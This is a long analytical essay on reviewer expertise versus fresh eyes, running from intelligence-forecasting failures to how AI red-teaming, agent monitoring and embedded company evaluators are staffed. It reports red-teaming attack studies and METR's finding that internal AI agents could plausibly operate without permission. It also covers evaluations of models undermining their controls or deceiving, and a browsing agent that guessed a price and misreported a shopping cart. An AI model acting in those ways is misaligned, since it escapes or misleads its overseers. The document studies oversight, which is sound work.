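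Two other cases in the essay concern long experience more directly. In August 1978, a political analyst who had worked on Iran for more than 20 years, spoke Farsi and had visited several times judged that the country wasn't even in a "pre-revolutionary" situation. The shah fell about five months later. After the Berlin Wall came down in 1989, a senior analyst who had been wrong about it remarked that the deeper his colleagues' expertise, the longer they had taken to see what was happening. These stories are some evidence that case familiarity can slow people down, but Davis himself calls such evidence anecdotal, and the remark about Berlin was one analyst's impression.

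### Insights that took more than a year

Some analysts do see a change before their colleagues. For *In Pursuit of Insight*, Wolfberg (2022) interviewed 36 of them, whom senior managers had nominated as creative, about how each had come to understand a new kind of problem. They had kept the problem in mind for almost 16 months on average, usually while doing other work. Most reported at least three insights, each building on the last. Moving these analysts to new subjects every year would have interrupted most of them before they understood the problem, if they had dropped their old problems when they moved.

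Many of the analysts were new to the job at the time, which weakens this as an argument for continuity. Fifteen of the 36 stories came from their first three years as analysts, and only five came from years four to six. The drop isn't just because fewer people reached the later years, since 30 of the interviewees had gone on to a fourth year. Other stories came from the beginning of a new assignment. Established experts sometimes resisted the insight. In one case, an analyst noticed from current details that two hostile countries were drawing closer together, while colleagues who relied on the historical pattern did not.

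The analysts chose which story to tell, and people may remember their first big insight best. Wolfberg also didn't interview anyone who had worked on a problem for 16 months without making progress, or who had reached an exciting conclusion that proved false. The interviews suggest that some problems need one person's attention for a long time, but not that the person has to be a veteran. A newcomer who stays for two years might therefore be a reasonable compromise.

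### Lost knowledge before 9/11

The 9/11 Commission, which investigated the attacks of 2001, thought that intelligence agencies had too little deep expertise, not too much. As Schmitt describes its argument in *Truth to Power*, analysts could safely spend time on detailed research during the Cold War. Afterwards, with no clear main enemy, agencies found it harder to invest in what the Commission called the "long-term accumulation of intellectual capital". They produced a major joint assessment of terrorism in 1995 and a perfunctory update in 1997, but no authoritative account of Osama bin Laden's organisation.

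The Commission's main criticism, though, was a lack of imagination, which more years on the subject might or might not have cured. The history is also more mixed than the Commission implied. Schmitt quotes a Senate committee that complained in the mid-1970s, during the Cold War, that CIA analysts focused on the latest information and lost sight of the accumulated evidence. The Commission's argument supports years of sustained research on a subject, but the same person doesn't have to do all of it, because an agency can also accumulate knowledge in its files and across a team.

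Both diagnoses can be right. In 1973 the analysts had a detailed but wrong theory of how Sadat would behave. Before 2001, few people in government had a developed picture of what bin Laden might do. People may need a theory to understand what the evidence means, even though having one can make them miss evidence against it.

### What hindsight and selection do to the evidence

Troop movements look like an obvious warning once we know that a war followed. Davis points out that critics who know the outcome overestimate how well they would have done themselves. A fair judgment of the analysts of 1973 would also have to count the occasions when similar movements did not lead to war and the specialists were right to stay calm.

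Studying only failures makes experts look even worse. Suppose specialists hold 90 of an agency's 100 country desks and newcomers hold the other ten. Over several years, 5% of the specialists and 10% of the newcomers miss a major event. Specialists would account for 4.5 of the 5.5 misses, or 82%, even though each specialist was half as likely as a newcomer to miss one.

Scored forecasts include successes as well as failures, but their averages can hide a bad miss on a rare disaster. Suppose a veteran has an average Brier score of 0.06 on ordinary questions and a newcomer has 0.09, where lower is better. One case in 100 is an upheaval, to which the veteran gave a 10% chance and the newcomer 50%, so they score 0.81 and 0.25 on it. The veteran still has the better overall average, about 0.07 compared with 0.09, despite her much worse forecast of the upheaval. Tetlock and Mellers make a similar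 point about analysts who are wrong only once, when they miss World War III.

The Canadian scores and Davis's stories don't necessarily conflict, because senior analysts could be better in general but slower to recognize the few events that matter most. To find out, researchers would have to score forecasts of upheavals separately, including experts' and newcomers' predictions of upheavals that never happened.

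Inquiries can also change analysts' behavior without improving their judgment. Mellers and colleagues describe how analysts accused of missing warning signs, as after 9/11, become quicker to raise an alarm, while those accused of seeing a threat that wasn't there, as with Iraq's supposed weapons, become more reluctant. This shifts their threshold for raising an alarm but doesn't change d′, their ability to tell real threats from false ones. A company that disciplines its AI reviewers after one notorious miss may likewise make them flag more outputs without making them better at spotting errors.

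### From forecasting to checking AI output

The analysts in these studies wrote their own forecasts or commented on colleagues' drafts, and none of them checked an AI's work. Forecasting and checking an AI's work both require people to judge how likely something is from incomplete evidence, and researchers can score both with the same formulas.

Veterans' advantage in forecasting is weak evidence that they would catch more AI errors, because the two tasks differ. A reviewer can often check an AI's claim against its source today, but a forecaster can't look up next year's election result. The forecaster will learn after the election whether she was right, whereas an error that a reviewer misses may never be found. A reviewer also sees the AI's answer before deciding, which exposes her to automation bias. She may have to find one bad output among 50 good ones, while the Canadian forecasts were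 split fairly evenly between events that happened and events that didn't.

CIA analysts' reviews of one another's drafts are a closer parallel. Some months before the Berlin Wall fell, an analyst wrote that the obstacles to German reunification were no longer strong enough to keep it off the agenda. According to Davis, well-informed colleagues each asked for small changes to avoid overstating the case, and a senior reviewer then almost entirely removed the argument from the paper's main conclusions. In AI review, these objections would count as false alarms about a correct output. Such experts might treat an AI's draft the same way if it departed from the accepted view, and might too easily approve one that repeated it. Davis also credits senior analysts with saving many junior colleagues from flawed assumptions, but nobody counted how often reviewers corrected such mistakes or weakened sound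 arguments.

Organisations that use AI could borrow the forecasters' method. Reviewers would state the probability that each output contains an error, as well as approving or rejecting it, and some outputs would contain planted errors. Two reviewers might both approve a flawed report, one after putting the chance of an error at 2% and the other at 40%. They would look the same in a record of approvals, although the second had noticed that something was wrong.

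## How AI monitoring and red-teaming are staffed

Interviews, company announcements and evaluators' reports show how AI companies staff monitoring and red-teaming, but unlike the Canadian forecasts, they include no scores. Interviews can reveal who does the work, how long they have done it and what gets in their way, while announcements show what a company has promised. Neither can show how many flaws a permanent tester finds that a temporary one would miss, but they do show which kinds of familiarity people can build in these jobs.

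### Who does the red-teaming

Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024), in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, describe red-teamers who range from salaried staff to children at a hacking conference. Zhang, Suh and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming*, classify red-teamers by pay, expertise and relationship to the organisation running the test. Both works are essays, not surveys, so they can't show how common each arrangement is. They also share two authors, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

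| | Tie to the company | What they bring | What they may lack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | Permanent job | Technical understanding of the model | Other expertise, and freedom to speak publicly |
| Contractors from outside firms | Hourly or per-task pay | Labour for companies without a team of their own | Job security and a career path |
| Domain experts | Contract or brief consultation | Knowledge of medicine, finance or security | Knowledge of how people use the AI |
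| Crowdworkers | Pay per task | Large numbers | Expertise at first, though they can develop it |
| Volunteers | Informal | Varied backgrounds | Any assurance that the company will act on their findings |

The groups also differ greatly in size. OpenAI asked more than 50 experts, mostly from cybersecurity and online safety, to test GPT-4 before its release in March 2023. For Anthropic, several hundred untrained crowdworkers tried to make an early chatbot misbehave and judged the results themselves. More than 2,000 volunteers tested large language models at the DEF CON hacking conference in 2023.

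Employees are in the best position to get to know one model well, but working closely with its developers may make them less creative testers. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) reached this conclusion in *Organization Matters* after interviewing 17 people in China who did red-teaming or closely related work. Their explanation is that these testers know how the developers trained the model and look for faults along the same lines, which would be much like the mind-sets Heuer described. But this explanation comes mainly from one interviewee, a university researcher, and knowing how a model was trained could equally well help a tester find its weak spots. A better test would be to time how long close colleagues and equally skilled strangers take to find a hidden flaw.

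Domain experts may know their subject well but have a poor understanding of the AI system. One team building an AI for psychological therapy brought in psychologists, who suggested standard questionnaires. The questionnaires were sound, but users became confused or impatient when an AI gave them, and the team had to shorten them. The psychologists' extensive experience came from a setting in which a person asks the questions.

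In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who create or evaluate collections of test prompts. The interviewees' disciplines influenced whether they treated red-teaming as open-ended exploration or as classification. A veteran and a newcomer from the same discipline may therefore overlook many of the same flaws.

### Short assignments, secrecy and strain

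More than half of the people Ren and colleagues interviewed had been red-teaming for less than a year, and none had done it for more than four years. One team consisted of four part-time interns. In a government project, six junior red-teamers tested a system that 17 senior engineers defended.

This doesn't prove that red-teamers leave quickly. Red-teaming of generative AI was a new job at the time, five of the interviewees were university researchers, and the average age was 26. But teams like these have few veterans for a newcomer to learn from.

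Project work limits case familiarity in particular. A contractor who tests a weather service in March and a shopping assistant in April gains experience of red-teaming, but he has little time to learn how either system works or who depends on it. He may also never hear whether the client fixed the flaws he reported, and without that feedback he can't learn which of his findings mattered. Gillespie and colleagues note that it is unclear how many of the problems red-teamers find get fixed.

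Secrecy makes it harder for red-teamers to pass on what they have learned. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) reports that organisations encourage or require red-teamers to keep vulnerabilities confidential. They have good security reasons, but a contractor may be unable to tell his next team what he found at the last one. Some red-teamers share strategies in informal online communities, which probably help more with general techniques than with knowledge of a particular system.

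Reviewers who stay in their jobs can still learn little about an AI system if their assignments are narrow. At a social media company, four people monitored an AI that wrote comments under users' posts. Each had a separate list of keywords, and they discussed only those keywords. After three years, a reviewer in that job might know her list by heart and still know very little about the system.

The work can also be distressing. Red-teamers may spend hours playing an abuser or a violent extremist and reading the model's responses. Pendse and colleagues mention reports of guilt, poor sleep and intrusive thoughts. They argue largely by comparison with soldiers, actors and content moderators, and they acknowledge that crowdworkers in Anthropic's early project felt positive about their tasks. Some red-teamers do suffer, but this evidence doesn't show how many.

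Strain can drive away the people who have learned the most about a type of harm. An interviewee at an online retailer told Ren and colleagues that men who were uncomfortable checking AI-generated pornography had moved to other work or left. Managers gradually gave the task to women, whom they considered less likely to quit. If the people who stay are those who can tolerate the material or can't easily refuse it, comparing them with newcomers won't isolate the effect of experience. Zhang and colleagues suggest introducing new staff to disturbing material in stages, which might help more of them stay.

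Some testers also felt pressure not to find too much. One contractor's boss hinted that his team should let the defenders win, and another contractor's managers ordered the team to stop after it exposed a serious weakness. Testing often began only when the software was finished, so a serious flaw meant expensive changes and a late release. Like the Argentine loan officers, these testers had reasons to keep bad news to themselves. Counting only the flaws they reported would therefore understate how many they noticed.

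### How instructions shape the findings

A tester who joins for a single project depends heavily on the instructions. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 earlier exercises and methods and found instructions ranging from one line to several hundred words. It then measured how much such differences matter.

Researchers took five sets of instructions from real red-teaming exercises and had a language model rewrite them into 45 versions. Each version named one of three kinds of harm, and the versions varied in how precisely they named it. An AI attacker used each version to make 100 attempts against each of five models, for a total of 22,500 attempts. A second AI judged the 20,812 usable results.

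| | Attempts that produced harmful output |
|---|---|
| Harm named broadly / more narrowly / very specifically | 18.3% / 16.1% / 17.3% |
| Short / medium / long instructions | 18.0% / 14.9% / 19.2% |
| With examples / without | 21.7% / 14.4% |
| With a definition of harm / without | 15.1% / 18.7% |

The researchers controlled how precisely the instructions named the harm, so that effect is fairly well supported, though it varied with the kind of harm. The figures for examples and definitions are weaker evidence. Only some of the five original sets contained examples, and other differences between the sets could explain the gap.

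The kind of harm named in the instructions typically changed the odds of success by a factor of 1.24, compared with 1.31 for the choice of model. Those factors would raise a 17% success rate to about 20% and 21%, respectively. The organisers' instructions can therefore matter nearly as much as the model they test, and a red team may find few flaws of a certain kind because nobody asked for them.

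Differences in instructions complicate any comparison of staff and crowdworkers. If staff get a broad request and crowdworkers get a page of definitions, the two groups may report different flaws for that reason alone. The success rate also doesn't show how many distinct flaws each group found, since a hundred successful attempts could all expose the same one.

No people took part in the simulation. An experienced red-teamer might read a badly written brief, realize what the client is worried about and test for that instead. If so, veterans' results should vary less than newcomers' when both receive the same set of good and bad briefs. Comparing the two groups this way would be a fairly easy test of whether experienced red-teamers know something the brief leaves out.

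### The case for automating the work

Keeping the same staff may matter less if software can find the flaws. In 2025, researchers analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 people at 30 language-model security challenges on a platform called Crucible. Automated approaches had a success rate of 69.5%, compared with 47.6% for manual ones.

Only 5.2% of the users, about 87 people, automated their attempts. They were probably better programmers, so their skill may explain part of the gap between them and the other users. Automation worked best on challenges that required systematic searching. On some challenges that required creative reasoning, people who succeeded by hand were often five times as fast as those who automated.

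Each challenge had a solution to aim for, but a red-teamer looking for an unknown flaw must first decide what would count as a flaw. The result therefore supports automating the search more than automating that decision. AI attackers have also improved, and in the simulation by Feffer and colleagues, a more advanced attacker succeeded more often against the same models.

Automation also helps teams with high turnover, because a script remains when its author leaves. But the script preserves only the knowledge she wrote down, and deciding what to test next may depend more on what she never recorded. In the interviews by Ren and colleagues, 11 of 15 red-teamers had high hopes for automated tools but didn't rely on the ones available, which they described as inaccurate or unsuited to their needs. Zhang and colleagues want tools that make human testers more skilled, for example by producing many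 variations on an expert's test.

### Small errors in an agent's work

Someone who monitors an AI agent often has to judge a finished job from a log of its actions. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of this task, using an agent that browses the web for its user. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who knew something about AI agents.

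In the first study, participants gave the agent three jobs at once. One was to calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six cases the agent couldn't find the child price and estimated it. Only three of those users noticed, and none of them got the right answer. Another participant read in the log that the agent had put three items in an online shopping cart and believed it, although the cart contained two.

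The second study compared three ways of summarizing a finished job. Participants recognized 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. The jobs differed between displays, so the checklist jobs may have been easier. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's procedure seemed reasonable. A sensible plan evidently made them less likely to suspect mistakes in carrying it out.

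For the third study, the researchers built a new display around the checklist, with links to the relevant parts of the log. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the old display and four with the new one. Accuracy was 72.9% with the old display (35 of 48 judgments correct) and 77.1% with the new one (37 of 48).

| | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers recognized, of 24 | 13 | 13 |
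| Correct answers rejected, of 24 | 2 | 0 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Confidence when accepting a correct answer (1 to 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |

The new display didn't help people catch more errors, but it helped them find errors faster, in about 230 seconds instead of 271, and they raised two fewer false alarms.

The change in confidence is more worrying. With the old display, people were less confident when they accepted a wrong answer, so a manager could have rechecked the low-confidence approvals. With the new display, they were about as confident in their wrong approvals as in their right ones, so low confidence no longer signalled an error. There were only 11 wrong approvals with each display, so the size of the effect is uncertain. But before an organisation relies on reviewers' confidence ratings, it should check that the ratings are lower for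 wrong approvals on the display its reviewers use.

Eight participants in the first study thought that with more time they would learn what the agent could do and where to check it. They may well have been right, but a one-hour session was too short to test whether they would gain this model familiarity. Case familiarity would have helped too. The aquarium charges Washington State residents a different price, and only two participants noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived elsewhere. A local parent who often buys tickets might have spotted the assumption at once, even without knowing anything about agents.

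### Evaluators inside the companies

Some monitoring of AI companies now takes place on their premises. OpenAI has supported independent tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4, according to its *Strengthening safety with external testing*. But outside evaluators often received a model only shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because some of the most serious risks may arise while a company is using a model internally before releasing it.

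In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. According to a Ukrainian news report, Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), six METR staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors, and Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues.

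METR publishes its own findings. Anthropic can't veto them, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and details of model architecture. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, without revealing what was removed. Sizov doesn't mention a date by which the six must leave.

Anthropic doesn't pay METR for this work, according to the Chinese news report *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (IT之家, 2026), and METR accepts no donations from AI companies or their employees. METR therefore avoids the dependence on fees that may have made state bank supervisors lenient, but it still depends on Anthropic for access.

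OpenAI followed in November with agreements for four assessors, listed in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* as METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask to delay publication. The rules also cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

At least two of the stays are short. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months examining whether models try to undermine their own alignment or the controls on them. Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, including what it was unable to examine. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week on-site assessment of how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behavior such as deception.

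Critics have focused on access. Safety researchers told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that the programme falls far short of what OpenAI had promised. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but argues that the terms don't provide the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged.

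A six-week stay gives an assessor little time to become too friendly with the staff, but also little time to learn which records are incomplete and whom to ask about them. An assessor who hopes to be invited back may be careful about what she writes even after a short stay.

### What inside access changed

For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' unedited reasoning, and gave it non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started operating without permission on a small scale, but couldn't have made such an operation very hard to stop. The second half of that conclusion depends partly on the companies' safeguards, which an outsider testing only the public models would know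 far less about.

METR also disclosed that its need for good working relationships had affected the project. It let companies withdraw without anyone finding out and objected to relatively few redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. METR stands by its conclusions. Leaving out weak and marginal claims may be ordinary good judgment, but readers can't check which claims METR omitted. Sending different METR staff next time wouldn't solve this, because the organisation would still need the companies' cooperation.

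In February 2026, Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophe from automating research and development. METR reviewed the argument and found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its own staff, which METR criticized for its small sample and coarse questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists nonpublic material from an earlier review that METR also considered, including five passages missing from a published report, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. Such access makes it easier to examine how a company reached its conclusion.

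METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It agreed because of its own tests of the model and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field of research. A reviewer who read only internal documents might therefore have reached a different conclusion, even after many years at the company.

### When a new model arrives every few weeks

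Google released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November 2026. It was the company's fourth model in seven weeks, according to the independent tester Artificial Analysis in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). At that pace, a reviewer has about two weeks to learn how a model behaves before the next one comes out.

A simple calculation with invented figures shows what this does to model familiarity. Suppose that each week a reviewer learns a tenth of what she doesn't yet know about the current model. When a new model replaces it, a share s of what she knows still applies. Let q be the share of her initial ignorance that remains when a model is replaced, which is 0.9 multiplied by itself once for each week of the model's life. After many replacements, what she knows just before each new one settles at

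(1 − q) / (1 − s·q).

| Share of knowledge that carries over | New model every 2 weeks | New model every 26 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 19% | 94% |
| 50% | 32% | 97% |
| 90% | 70% | 99% |

When a new model arrives every two weeks, it matters a great deal how much of a reviewer's knowledge carries over from the last one. If 90% carries over, a reviewer with ten years' experience knows more than three times as much about the current model as a colleague who started on the day of its release, but if nothing carries over, she knows no more than he does. With a new model every six months, this hardly matters because reviewers have time to learn each model from scratch.

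Organisations don't have to adopt every release, and models that a company releases close together may behave similarly in many ways. In practice, it matters how much of a reviewer's knowledge belongs in the top row of the table and how much in the bottom row.

Knowledge of the case should carry over almost completely, and knowledge of the company should also last. Apollo Research points out that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures, controls and norms as on the model. An evaluator who finds that the company's monitoring software doesn't cover one department can check that department again after the next release.

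Criticism of a method stays useful longer than a judgment about one model. METR's view that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of this kind covered that model and less capable ones, so it doesn't apply to a stronger successor. METR's objection to small surveys with coarse questions will apply to any later report that uses them. What Transluce learns about OpenAI's tests may also remain useful after the models it sees are no longer in use.

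General patterns seem to carry over from one model to another better than details do. Feffer and colleagues found the same main effects of instructions when they used a more advanced model as the attacker or the target. However, the success rates changed, and the five original targets differed considerably. Knowledge of how a model writes can carry over less well, since a new model's text fooled one of the five frequent AI users who could spot AI text.

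Knowledge of particular flaws also becomes at least partly outdated. A manager told one of the red-teamers in China not to bother with published techniques, because the engineers would already have fixed those weaknesses. But a flaw fixed in one model could reappear in the next. Teams can test for old flaws automatically on every release, which leaves people free to look for new ones.

Trust in the old model may be the most dangerous thing reviewers carry over to a new one, as Clauser's warning to radiologists about software updates suggests. If the old model never made arithmetic errors, a newcomer who hasn't yet learned to skip checking the arithmetic may be the one who catches the new model's first mistake.
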